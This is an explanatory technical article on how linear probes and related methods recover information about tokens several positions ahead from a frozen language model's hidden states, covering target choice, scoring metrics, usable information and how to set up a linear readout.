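# How probes recover future-token information from frozen language model activations

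## Background: hidden states, next-token training and probes

Large language models write text one small piece, called a token, at a time. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token; a program picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Each run also produces vectors of intermediate numbers, some of which carry information about text several tokens ahead. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict what a model will write beyond the next token from the vector it computes at a single position. In their example, GPT-J-6B, an open model with about six billion adjustable weights, continues the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The question is whether the vector at "in", when the model's next output will be "New", already contains information about "York".

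### From tokens to a prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, each of which is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-J's vocabulary has 50,400 entries. If each word of the example counts as one token, "Madison" is at position 1 and "in" is at position 6. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers. It then passes the vectors through 28 layers, each of which produces a new vector, called the hidden state, for every position. We write h(t, l) for the hidden state at position t after layer l. The embedding h(6, 0) depends only on the word "in", while h(6, 28) can depend on all six words.

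The model in question is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and a transformer layer has two parts. Each part adds its result to the vector it received instead of replacing it:

h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

A hidden state is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers. What one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them removes it.

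The feed-forward part works on each position separately, so information can pass from "Garden" to "in" only through attention. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, both set out the steps. Learned matrices turn the hidden state at each position into three shorter vectors: a query, which describes what the position is looking for; a key, which works as a label; and a value, which holds the content to pass on. The layer compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to i, converts the comparisons into weights a(i, j) that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

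attention output at i = Σ a(i, j) · v(j), summed over j ≤ i

A layer does this several times in parallel, with different matrices, and combines the results. The sum stops at i, so the position of "Garden" receives no information from "located". Of the six positions, only "in" receives information from the whole prompt.

Because of the same restriction, the hidden states of earlier tokens don't change when a new token is added. Programs therefore store the keys and values of all past positions, in every layer, in a key-value cache. When "New" is added as token 7, the model computes hidden states only for position 7 and reads the keys and values of the first six tokens from the cache. Keys and values are linear projections of hidden states, so any information position 7 gets from "in" comes from the vectors h(6, l).

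Only some of these hidden states are used at later positions. Attention in layer l takes its input from the states that layer l−1 produced, so h(6, 0) to h(6, 27) feed later positions, while h(6, 28) is used only to predict "New". A researcher may be able to read "York" clearly from h(6, 28), but that information can affect the rest of the text only through the choice of the next token. Whether a state can store information for later positions therefore depends on its layer as much as on its position.

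The model rescales h(6, 28) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, and "New" has the highest. The program appends "New" to the text, and the model then predicts "York" from h(7, 28) and "City" from h(8, 28). "York" is therefore normally predicted from the state at "New", one position after the state under examination.

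The offset k counts how far ahead of the examined position the target token lies. If the examined position is "in", then "New" has k = 1, "York" has k = 2 and "City" has k = 3. The ordinary next token is k = 1, and the interesting cases begin at k = 2. Some papers count from zero. *Future Lens* assigns N = 0 to the next token, so k = N + 1.

### Why "York" might already be there

Developers train such a model by running it over existing text and adjusting the weights so that, at every position, the actual next token gets more probability. At "in", the training score depends only on the probability given to "New", not "York". In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) point out that one could reasonably expect the hidden state there to hold only what helps predict "New". Researchers have found this on certain synthetic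 tasks.

The expectation overlooks the cache of keys and values that later positions use. Training minimises the sum of the losses at all positions, and the loss at position 7, where the right answer is "York", depends partly on the keys and values from position 6. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) show this by treating each position i as if it had its own copy θ(i) of the weights. The training gradient is then the sum, over every position i and every position j ≥ i, of the derivative of the loss at j with respect to θ(i). Terms with j = i improve the immediate prediction. Terms with j > i train the computation at position i to produce information that a later position can use, even if that information doesn't help predict the next token.

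So training can reward a model for storing information about "York" at "in". But the information could be there without that reward, because the features that best predict "New" may also happen to help predict "York". Wu and colleagues call the first case pre-caching and the second breadcrumbs. Rofin and colleagues describe a third way the information could get there. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position will tend to appear at others where it has no use.

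Rofin and colleagues tested this on Othello, a board game in which the position of the pieces determines the legal moves. Their transformer had learned only to predict the next legal move, but linear probes could still recover the state of squares with no bearing on that move better than chance. The probes did less well on these squares than on the relevant ones, and the gap widened in deeper layers. By retraining the model and splitting every weight update into its sources, they found that the loss on the immediate next move had no measurable effect on how the model represented the irrelevant squares. That representation came from the losses at later moves and from weight sharing. The result shows that next-token training can leave more information in a hidden state than predicting the next token requires, although Othello is very different from English prose.

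Elhage and colleagues observed that embeddings and unembeddings occupy a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, and they believed that models often set aside parts of the stream for tokens other than the current one. They still expected heavy competition for space, because a single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

How much information a hidden state contains about future tokens depends on the training objective. Some developers train models to predict several tokens at once. *LightMTP* (2026) compares these models with ordinary next-token models by fitting probes to their last hidden states at offsets k from 1 to 20. Probes on the multi-token models were generally more accurate beyond the next token, but often less accurate at k = 1. The variant with the highest accuracy from k = 2 to k = 5 fell below the next-token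 model from k = 12 onwards. An ordinary model's hidden states therefore contain less information about the next few tokens than they could with different training.

### Probes and frozen models

Activations are the numbers that a network computes on a particular input, hidden states among them; weights are the numbers that stay the same from one input to the next. A probe is any procedure, trained or untrained, that turns activations into a prediction. In the simplest trained case the procedure is a formula with one matrix W and one vector b,

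predicted probabilities = softmax(W·h + b),

and a researcher fits W and b on many pairs of a hidden state and the token that turned up k places later. The technique is older than the question about future tokens. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace its spread to work between 2016 and 2019 that tested whether syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length could be extracted from a layer's activations.

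The model under study stays frozen, meaning its weights do not change during probing. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) specifies that this rules out fine-tuning, small trainable add-on modules, and direct edits to the weights. If the weights could change while a researcher trained the probe, the training might itself put "York" into the state at "in", and a good score would not be evidence about the original model. Several methods do overwrite a hidden state in the middle of a run, or feed the model input vectors that correspond to no real word, but they leave the weights unchanged.

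Freezing the language model also does not prevent the probe from learning patterns in the text. With enough training data, a probe can learn that "York" often follows "New", and can then predict "York" from a hidden state that encodes only "New". Wu and colleagues note that probes are known to overestimate what a representation contains when they learn the task themselves.

The simplest probes recover information only a few tokens ahead in ordinary text, most of which has no case as easy as "New York City". *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports results for linear probes of the form above on passages from the Pile, a large general collection of text. In all three models tested, accuracy fell with each additional token ahead, and at eight tokens it was no longer clearly better than a baseline that used only word frequency.

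### Present, readable, used

"Does the state at 'in' contain 'York'?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

The model computes h(6, l) from the six words and its own weights, so anyone who has the prompt and the model could work out "York" without looking at the state. Saying that the state contains this information must therefore mean that some procedure of limited power can extract it from the state. Researchers have formalised this idea as usable information.

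Different methods recover different amounts of information from the same hidden states. Pal and colleagues copied hidden states from layer 14 of GPT-J into runs on unrelated prompts and checked whether the model then produced the token at k = 2. For states taken at tokens of four or more characters, accuracy was 18 per cent with generic hand-written prompts and 52 per cent with a prompt made of learned vectors. The states were the same in both tests, so the lower figure reflected the limits of the hand-written prompts at least as much as those of GPT-J. A low score from one method is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, while a high score is good evidence that it is present, provided that the probe did not learn the answer in its own training.

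A probe's score, however high, cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe recovers. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that successful decoding establishes only that the information is available, not how far it shapes the representation. Evidence of use comes from intervention, which means changing the information inside the model and checking whether the output changes with it.

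In English, the choice between "a" and "an" is a case where all three questions have the same answer. The choice depends on the sound of the following word, so a model about to produce the article has a reason to anticipate the token at k = 2. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, fitted linear maps to the hidden states from which three small models predict the article. In late layers, the map's top five candidates included the following word in at most about 90 per cent of cases, far more often than in a comparison with randomly chosen tokens. This figure is raised by their keeping only cases in which the model's top predictions for both the article and the next word were correct. They then altered the state along the single direction that separates forecasts of words starting with a vowel sound from forecasts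 of words starting with a consonant sound. At the best layers, this switched the article in roughly 84 to 90 per cent of cases, which shows that the models use the sound of the forecast word. The rest of the word's identity could also be decoded, but the models may not have been using it at that point.

Probes can recover information from hidden states even when deleting that information doesn't affect the model's accuracy. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the correct closing bracket depends on which opening bracket is still unmatched. Probes recovered nesting depth from the hidden states, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Deleting the directions the probe used to predict depth did not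 reduce the model's accuracy on those versions. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for blocking a random link. However, interventions on queries and keys showed that the depth directions do influence where attention goes, so a conclusion about whether the model uses depth applies only to the intervention tested.

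Five types of methods address these questions. A linear readout applies one learned matrix to a hidden state and scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for offset k. Masked completion appends placeholder tokens to the prompt and reads the model's predictions at their positions, so it can use the whole cache rather than a single state. A transplant copies a hidden state into a run on an unrelated prompt, and the model continues from there, sometimes with a soft prompt, which is a short sequence of learned input vectors. A trained decoder is a separate language model, or an adapted copy of the original, that learns to generate text from an activation. Activation patching keeps the original task but replaces a hidden state with one from a contrasting run, such as a prompt about a landmark in another city, to see whether the continuation changes.

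## Choose the target and the score

Interpreting a probe's accuracy requires knowing what counted as a correct answer. Suppose a model has read "She moved to", and a researcher wants to know what the hidden state at "to" contains about the token two positions later (k = 2). For the next token, the model gives "New" a probability of 0.5, "San" 0.3 and "Los" 0.2. After "New", it gives "York" 0.9 and "Jersey" 0.1; after "San", "Francisco" 0.8 and "Diego" 0.2; and after "Los", "Angeles" 1.

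If a program samples each token of the continuation in proportion to its probability, "York" appears at k = 2 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. "Francisco" has probability 0.24, "Angeles" 0.20, "Diego" 0.06 and "Jersey" 0.05. A probe that receives only the state at "to" does best by always answering "York", which is right 45 per cent of the time. This probe is predicting the marginal target, the token at offset k without the tokens in between. For the conditional target, the probe also receives the token at k = 1, so it can answer "York" after "New", "Francisco" after "San" and "Angeles" after "Los". These answers are right with probability 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.20 = 0.89, or 89 per cent of the time. If the program instead decodes greedily, taking the most probable token at each step, the continuation is always "New York" and a perfect probe reaches 100 per cent.

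| Target at k = 2 | Best possible top-1 accuracy | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text, marginal | 45% | 1.94 bits |
| Sampled text, conditional | 89% | 0.45 bits |
| Greedy text | 100% | 0 bits |

The last column gives the entropy, −Σ p · log₂ p, which measures how uncertain the token remains for someone who knows the model's exact probabilities. For the conditional target, the column gives the average entropy over the three possible first tokens.

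All three rows describe the same model and the same hidden state. A probe that scores 44 per cent on the marginal target for sampled text is almost perfect, while one that scores 60 per cent on greedy text misses a good deal. Scores on different targets are therefore not comparable. Dividing each score by its ceiling would help here, but over a whole dataset the ceiling is an average that researchers seldom compute. With c for the context, x for the token at k = 1 and y for the token at k = 2, it is

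marginal ceiling = average over c of max_y p(y | c)

conditional ceiling = average over c of Σ_x p(x | c) · max_y p(y | c, x)

The conditional ceiling is never the lower of the two, because the probe may pick a different best answer for each x.

### Whose text, and how the program picks it

The other 55 per cent depends on random draws made during sampling. To sample a token, a program can draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and write "New" if u is below 0.5, "San" if it lies between 0.5 and 0.8, and "Los" otherwise. A theorem in *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (2025) shows that the context and the earlier draws together fix the distribution of any later token. The model computes the state at "to" before the program draws u, so the state cannot contain u, and no probe can recover it. Greedy decoding involves no draws, so its ceiling is 100 per cent.

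Greedy text also has a drawback, because it keeps only one continuation even when the model gives others substantial probability. If "New" instead had probability 0.4 and "York" followed it 60 per cent of the time, while "Los" had 0.35, the greedy continuation would still be "New York". But "York" would have a marginal probability of only 0.24, against 0.35 for "Angeles". A probe that correctly reported "Angeles" as the most probable token at k = 2 would be marked wrong against the greedy text.

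Some researchers take the target from existing text instead. *LightMTP* scores its probes on held-out documents from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The writer's choices introduce randomness, as sampling does when the model generates the text, but their true probabilities are unknown, so the highest achievable score is unknown too. A wrong answer may also come from the language model's prediction rather than from the probe. If the writer moved her to Paris, the probe's answer is marked wrong even if it correctly reads "New York" from the state. Scores on existing text therefore measure how well a state predicts what people write, rather than how well it predicts the model's own continuation.

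Many studies of frozen models use the second kind of target. *Where's the Plan?* uses passages from the Pile only as prompts and takes each model's greedy continuations as targets. Goel, Gagrani and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing*, accept a predicted token only if it exactly matches what the model produces, and count the accepted tokens per run of the model. They report this count for greedy decoding and for sampling at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The highest possible score differs between the two settings, so a lower score under sampling would not by itself mean that the predictions were worse.

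### One token or a whole distribution

A researcher can also train the probe to reproduce the model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) train probes this way in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* to recover the ordinary next-token prediction from earlier layers. They do this because a probe trained on the actual tokens can lower its loss by learning facts about text that the model never learned. Learning such facts does not help a probe match the model's own distribution.

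Beyond k = 1, "the model's distribution" can mean either the marginal p(y | c), which in the example spreads over all five second words, or p(y | c, x), the distribution the model outputs once the token x is in place. The second is easier to get because an ordinary run of the model produces it at every position. In their study of "a" and "an", Kim and Lee use the second, training their map to match the model's output distribution one position later, when the article is already there.

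With sampled text, this choice sets a minimum for the probe's average error. The probe has to give one answer for "to", whichever city comes next. The answer with the smallest average error, measured by the KL divergence defined below, is the marginal, which is the average of the three conditional distributions. Its error is 1 bit when "New" comes next, 1.74 bits for "San" and 2.32 bits for "Los", or 1.49 bits on average. This average equals the difference between the two entropies in the table. A researcher who measured it might call the probe poor, even though no probe could do better.

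The training target and the scored target can also differ: Kim and Lee train on a distribution but score their map on single words.

### Computing the marginal from the model

The marginal can be calculated from the model without any probe. Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025), in *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference*, run the model once for each possible next token and add up the results:

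p(y | c) = Σ_x p(x | c) · p(y | c, x)

For "She moved to" this takes three extra runs. In general it takes one extra run per vocabulary entry, which for GPT-J would mean 50,400 runs at k = 2 and about 2.5 billion at k = 3. Mehra and colleagues therefore keep only the most probable next tokens that together cover 99 per cent of the probability, and rescale the result to sum to one.

They tested the sum on two families of open models, Pythia and Llama 3, by checking whether the reference token at k = 2 was among the five most probable. Accuracy was higher for translation than for open-ended text and rose with model size. Both patterns follow from how certain the next token is. A German source sentence leaves few options for its English translation, and larger models concentrate their probability on fewer next tokens. This concentration also raises the maximum accuracy a marginal probe can reach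 on a large model's own sampled text, whatever the hidden states contain, so higher probe accuracy in larger models does not necessarily mean that their hidden states hold more information about future tokens. In the open-ended test, the reference text came from GPT-4o, so the target was neither human writing nor the tested model's own output.

The sum is a reference for judging probes. On text sampled from the model itself, no probe restricted to the context can have a lower average cross-entropy than this exact marginal. However, a high score for the sum is not evidence that the state at "to" contains "York", because the calculation feeds "New" back into the model to compute the rest.

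Mehra and colleagues also show how far a trained predictor can fall short of this reference. They copied the last layer of each of four Pythia models and trained the copy to predict the token at k = 2 in translations, keeping the rest of the model frozen. Top-5 accuracy was 50 to 61 per cent, compared with 68 to 78 per cent for the sum. They conclude that the hidden layers specialise early in the next token and have probably discarded information about later ones. The comparison doesn't settle this, because the sums came from models they had lightly fine-tuned on the translation data, and each sum used every layer for every candidate token, while the trained predictor had only one layer. The information may have been present in a form that one layer could not use.

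### Marginal or conditional

Marginal predictions give the probability of each future token separately, so they do not show which tokens occur together in a phrase. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) train models with several output heads, each of which predicts one future token from the context alone. Even if such heads were perfect, sampling both tokens of the city name from them independently would produce an impossible pair like "San York" or "New Angeles" 62 per cent of the time. *Ideas in Inference-time Scaling can Benefit Generative Pre-training Algorithms* (2025) gives the example "high house", which mixes the poker hands "high card" and "full house". *K-Forcing* (2026) proves that when the training objective scores each position separately, the best possible predictor recovers only the marginals. So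 accurate marginal probes at k = 1, 2 and 3 do not show that a state contains a particular three-token continuation.

A method can predict the whole phrase using the chain rule, p(x, y | c) = p(x | c) · p(y | c, x), and supply the true x when it predicts y. This is called teacher forcing, and it leads to the conditional target. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (2025) warns that a predictor trained this way may rely on the supplied tokens and ignore the hidden state. That paper is about training new models, but a probe on a frozen model carries the same risk. In the example, a table of which word usually follows "New", "San" and "Los" in city names would reach 89 per cent without using any activations.

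Supplying the token at k = 1 removes 1.49 of the 1.94 bits of uncertainty about the token at k = 2, leaving 0.45. The 1.49 bits concern the choice between "New", "San" and "Los", and the other 0.45 concern the choice among destinations that share a first token. A researcher needs the marginal target to test whether the model has already anticipated a destination when it reaches "to". The conditional target is for the narrower question of whether the state contains information about "York" beyond what "New" provides.

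With greedy text, both ceilings are 100 per cent because the context already determines the token in between. One target is still easier, since a probe that receives "New" doesn't have to extract it from the state. Pal and colleagues use greedy text. Their linear probes receive only the state, while their transplants also receive the tokens in between, so the two kinds of score measure slightly different abilities.

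Marginal ceilings also tend to fall as the offset grows, even if the hidden states are equally informative throughout. Gloeckle and colleagues distinguish choice points, where the text could go several ways, from the easy tokens that follow once the choice is made. At k = 1, a choice point makes one prediction hard. At k = 5, it can make five predictions hard, because five positions come before the choice point and have their target at or after it. Some of the decline in probe scores at larger offsets comes from this effect, so it would remain even with a perfect probe.

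### Positions and layers

Most studies exclude some positions, and the exclusion rule can change the ceiling. Suppose a researcher samples continuations of "She moved to" but keeps only those in which the model's top prediction for the next token was correct. Every remaining continuation starts with "New", so always answering "York" is right 90 per cent of the time instead of 45, even though the probe still receives only the state at "to". If the researcher also requires the model's top prediction for the second token to be correct, only "New York" is left and the ceiling is 100 per cent.

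Pal and colleagues keep only positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly, and they report accuracy by the model's confidence in that prediction. At k = 2, their best method was right in 26 per cent of cases where confidence was below 30 per cent, and in 95 per cent of cases where it was above 90 per cent. Average accuracy therefore depends heavily on the share of high-confidence positions in the sample.

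Other studies choose positions for their structure. *Where's the Plan?* gives models the first line of a rhyming couplet and probes the state at the line break for the last word of the second line, which comes eight tokens later on average. These probes did far better than probes for the eighth token ahead in ordinary text from the Pile. The paper interprets this as a sign that models represent the rhyme in advance because the task requires it. That may well be right, but part of the gap arises because the rhyme limits which words can end the couplet, and ordinary text has no such limit on the eighth token ahead. The paper also reports a looser score that accepts any word with the right rhyme. This score can be high even if the state encodes only the sound of the word's ending.

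The experimenter must also choose which layer to probe. *LightMTP* reads only the last layer, because the training methods it compares act directly on it. In an ordinary model, information about later tokens may be easier to find in earlier layers. Pal and colleagues found that their learned prompts predicted the token at k = 1 best from the last layer, but later tokens best from the middle layers. A low score at the last layer therefore doesn't show that earlier layers lack the information.

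### What each score rewards and hides

Once the target is fixed, a researcher can score a prediction in several ways. In the formulas below, q is the probe's distribution over the vocabulary, p is the model's distribution, and y is the token that actually appeared. Top-k accuracy usually uses k for the length of a list, but k is already the offset here, so the formulas use m for the length instead.

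**Top-m accuracy** is the share of cases in which y is among the m tokens with the highest probability under q. It depends only on the ranking, so it ignores how much probability the correct token received. The task gets easier quickly as m grows. For the marginal target in the example, the best possible accuracy is 45 per cent with one guess, 69 with two, 89 with three and 100 with five. In *Your LLM Knows the Future*, Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025) appended placeholders to the question "what is two plus two?" and found the correct future tokens among the model's top 200 candidates. After fine-tuning, they were in the top 10. The top-200 result shows some information about the continuation, but a list of 200 candidates does little to identify the answer.

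**Precision@m** reverses the test. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, define it as the share of cases in which the probe's single top guess is among the m most probable tokens under the model:

Precision@m = average of 1 if argmax q is in the top m of p, otherwise 0

With m = 1 and a greedy target, Precision@m is the same as top-1 accuracy. With m = 5, the two scores can differ widely. A probe that always predicts "Jersey" matches about 5 per cent of sampled continuations, but it has a perfect Precision@5 against the marginal because "Jersey" is one of the model's five candidates. Mehra and colleagues' "top-5 accuracy" is therefore a different measurement from Precision@5.

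**Surprisal**, which Yom Din and colleagues define alongside it, is the negative log probability that the model gives to the probe's top guess:

surprisal = −log₂ p(argmax q)

Lower surprisal is better. Unlike accuracy, surprisal gives partial credit for a plausible wrong answer. But it ignores everything about the probe's distribution q except the top guess, and its value depends on which reference distribution p the researcher uses. For example, "York" has a surprisal of 1.15 bits under the marginal distribution but only 0.15 bits under the distribution after "New".

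**Cross-entropy** uses the probability the probe gave to the right token:

cross-entropy = average of −log₂ q(y)

Cross-entropy is low when a probe is confident and right, and very high when it is confident and wrong. If the probe gives zero probability to even one token that actually occurs, the average is infinite. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the cross-entropy in bits. A high cross-entropy can mean that the probe is weak or that the target is unpredictable. On sampled text, the best possible value is the entropy, which is 1.94 bits in the example.

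**KL divergence** from the model's distribution removes that floor, provided that p is the marginal:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) · log₂ ( p(y) / q(y) )

On text sampled from p, the expected cross-entropy equals the entropy of p plus this divergence, so a perfect probe has zero divergence however uncertain the model is. A probe scores better by matching the model's predictions, including its mistakes. Where the model can't predict much about what comes next and falls back on common words, a probe that has learned only word frequencies may match it closely.

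Three hypothetical probes show how the scores can rank probes differently when the target is the marginal. The first outputs the exact marginal. The second gives "York" a probability of 0.9 and each of the other four words 0.025. The third matches the marginal except that it gives "York" 0.34 and "Francisco" 0.35.

| Probe | Top-1 accuracy | Surprisal of top guess | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
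|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact marginal | 45% | 1.15 bits | 1.94 bits | 0 bits |
| Overconfident | 45% | 1.15 bits | 3.00 bits | 1.06 bits |
| Top two swapped | 24% | 2.06 bits | 1.99 bits | 0.05 bits |

Accuracy and surprisal don't distinguish the first two probes, although the second gets the probabilities badly wrong. The third probe scores poorly on both, although its distribution is almost right. Readers can tell these cases apart if a study reports accuracy together with cross-entropy or KL divergence. All of these scores apply to single tokens, so researchers who train a decoder to write whole sentences usually need looser ones, such as text-embedding similarity or another model's judgment.

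### Usable information

Cross-entropy also provides a way to define how much information an activation contains for a given kind of probe. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) start from a predictive family V, the set of predictors an observer may use. For a linear readout, V contains the predictors given by every possible choice of W and b. They define the remaining uncertainty about Y, given the activation H, as the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach:

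H_V(Y | H) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[h](y)

H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no activation and can learn only how frequent each token is. V-information is the drop from one to the other:

I_V(H → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | H)

If token frequencies alone give a cross-entropy of 10 bits and the best linear readout reaches 7, the state contains 3 bits of linearly usable information about the target. Xu and colleagues require the probe family V to include probes that ignore the activation, so this difference, called V-information, is never negative. When V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information, the classical measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

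The restriction to a family matters because mutual information doesn't measure how hard it is to extract an answer. In Xu and colleagues' example, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, because an observer with unlimited computing power could break the code. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), which applies V-information to probes, makes a similar point about language models. If every sentence had its own serial number, the numbers would have as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as a trained model's hidden states do, but nobody could build a useful probe on the serial numbers.

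A small example shows how processing can increase V-information without increasing mutual information. Suppose a state contains two numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the model will write "York" if they are equal and "Diego" if they differ. The two numbers determine the word, so the mutual information between the state and the word is 1 bit. A linear readout can only use a weighted sum of a and b, and no such sum separates the equal pairs from the unequal ones. Its best prediction is fifty-fifty, so the linear V-information is 0 bits. If a feed-forward layer then computes the product a·b and adds it to the state, the linear readout can predict the word from the product's sign. The linear V-information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information remains 1 bit.

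Under the data processing inequality, no function of a variable can have more mutual information with a target than the variable itself. Processing can increase V-information, however, and *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is because processing can make existing information more usable without creating any. In a transformer, feed-forward steps cannot add mutual information at "to", but attention can, because it brings in material from earlier positions. Even with attention, a hidden state can never score higher than the whole prompt on mutual information alone.

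Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, object that probe losses depend on the complexity of the target and can violate the data processing inequality. Instead, they compress groups of hidden states into a small set of discrete codes and estimate the mutual information between the codes for the prompt and the codes for the later text. They found that the states before the output retained information about later tokens when the task required looking ahead, but that the dependence was concentrated near the next token when local syntax was enough.

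Their first objection applies even to V-information, because a target with more varied tokens has more bits to recover. Bits from different targets are therefore no more comparable than accuracies. Their second objection doesn't apply when the goal is to measure what a linear readout can extract, because such a measure should rise when a layer makes "York" easier to extract. The number of codes caps the estimate, and the compression discards detail, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use their figures only for comparisons within one experiment. Their measure also describes averages over many prompts and doesn't identify the token that a particular state predicts.

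*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) extends V-information to single cases by comparing the probability of the correct token with and without the input. If the probe gives "York" a probability of 0.45 and token frequencies give it 0.01, the activation contributed log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. The value can be negative for a single case, although the average cannot. For example, it is −1 bit if the probe gives the correct token half the probability that its frequency would.

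For conditional targets, the useful quantity is what the activation adds to the tokens already supplied. Hewitt and colleagues define it by giving the supplied information B to both predictors:

I_V(H → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, H)

With "New" as B, this measures how much the state at "to" improves a prediction of "York" that already uses "New". Fitting separate probes to the state and to "New" and subtracting their scores would not give the same answer. A state that contained only the rarer facts, such as when "Jersey" follows, might predict worse than "New" does and still improve the prediction when the two are combined.

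Researchers estimate all these quantities by training a probe and measuring its cross-entropy on new text. Training may not find the best probe in the family, and a probe trained on too few examples does worse on new text than the best one would. The measured V-information therefore tends to be too low, provided the estimate for token frequencies is accurate. This risk is considerable for future tokens because a full linear readout from GPT-J's states to its vocabulary has about 206 million weights to fit.

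## Set up a linear readout

A researcher can test whether the hidden state at "in" contains "York" by fitting one matrix that maps hidden states to predictions of the token at k = 2. The matrix's score shows how much information about the marginal target it can extract from one hidden state.

### From text to a test score

The first step is to run the frozen model over a large body of text and store h(t, l) for the chosen positions and layers, along with the tokens that follow. One run is enough for every offset because later tokens do not change earlier states. If the target is the model's own continuation, the program stores the states while the model generates. In GPT-J, 28 layers of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each take about 229 kilobytes per position, or 23 gigabytes for the 100,000 positions that Pal and colleagues sampled for training.

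The researcher then divides the documents into training, validation and test sets. Each document should go into only one set, because positions in the same document are far from independent. An article about Madison Square Garden may contain "New York" thirty times. If some of those positions are in the training set and others in the test set, a probe can learn to predict "York" for any state that resembles the states from this article. It will then score well on the test positions without having learned anything that holds for other articles.

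Each combination of layer and offset gets its own probe, since a state may store the tokens at k = 2 and k = 5 differently. Pal and colleagues covered 28 layers and four offsets, so they needed 112 probes for each kind of matrix they tried. Training adjusts the matrix to lower the cross-entropy on the training set, or the KL divergence if the target is the model's own distribution.

The validation set is for choosing the learning rate, the penalty on large weights, the number of passes through the data, and the layer if the study reports only the best one. The test set is only for the final score, because choosing the layer on it would inflate that score. With 1,000 test tokens and a true accuracy of 25 per cent, measured scores have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If 28 layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be almost 3 points too high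 on average. Neighbouring layers tend to make the same errors, so the real excess is smaller, but it can still change the result of a close comparison.

### Two kinds of matrix

The direct form is the simple probe from earlier, softmax(W · h + b), which maps the hidden state h straight to a probability for each token in the vocabulary. If the hidden state has d numbers and the vocabulary has V tokens, W has d columns and V rows, one for each token. The score for "York" is the dot product of its row with h, plus its entry in b.

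The other form reuses the matrix with which the model itself turns states into tokens. The model predicts the token at position t + k from the last-layer state one position earlier, h(t + k − 1, L), where L is the number of layers. A probe can estimate that later state from the present one and pass the estimate through the model's own output step:

ĥ = A · h(t, l) + c

q = softmax(U · norm(ĥ))

Here U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final rescaling. In the example, A maps h(6, l), the state at "in", to an estimate of h(7, 28), the state at "New" that GPT-J uses to predict "York".

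Without the rescaling, the second form, U · (A · h + c), equals (U · A) · h + U · c, so it is a special case of the direct form with W = U · A. A is the only new matrix, and it has d² weights, compared with d · V for W. W therefore has V/d times as many weights, which is a large factor in current models. *Where's the Plan?* gives the sizes of the three newer models below.

| Model | d | V | Weights in W | Weights in A |
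|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 4,096 | 50,400 | 206 million | 17 million |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 151,936 | 778 million | 26 million |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5,376 | 262,208 | 1,410 million | 29 million |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8,192 | 128,256 | 1,051 million | 67 million |

The restriction matters most for rare tokens. In the direct form, the "York" row of W starts with no information about the word, and the probe must learn the row's thousands of weights from a handful of examples with "York" as the target. In the second form, the row is the "York" row of U multiplied by A. All training examples help to fit A, so even a token that never occurs as a target gets a usable row.

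The second form can miss information that the direct form would find, because it works only if a single matrix can map the model's representation of future tokens to its representation of output tokens. If a model stored each future word along its own arbitrary direction, the second form would fail, but the direct form could still learn each direction in W. In GPT-J, Pal and colleagues found the two forms about equally accurate, with the second marginally better in the last few layers.

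Kim and Lee restricted A further by requiring it to be orthogonal, so that it can rotate or reflect a state but not stretch it. This leaves about half of the d² weights free. Forecasts from late layers were about as accurate as with an unrestricted matrix. The constraint also makes A easy to invert, and they used the inverse to map the direction for vowel sounds back to the position where the model predicts "a" or "an".

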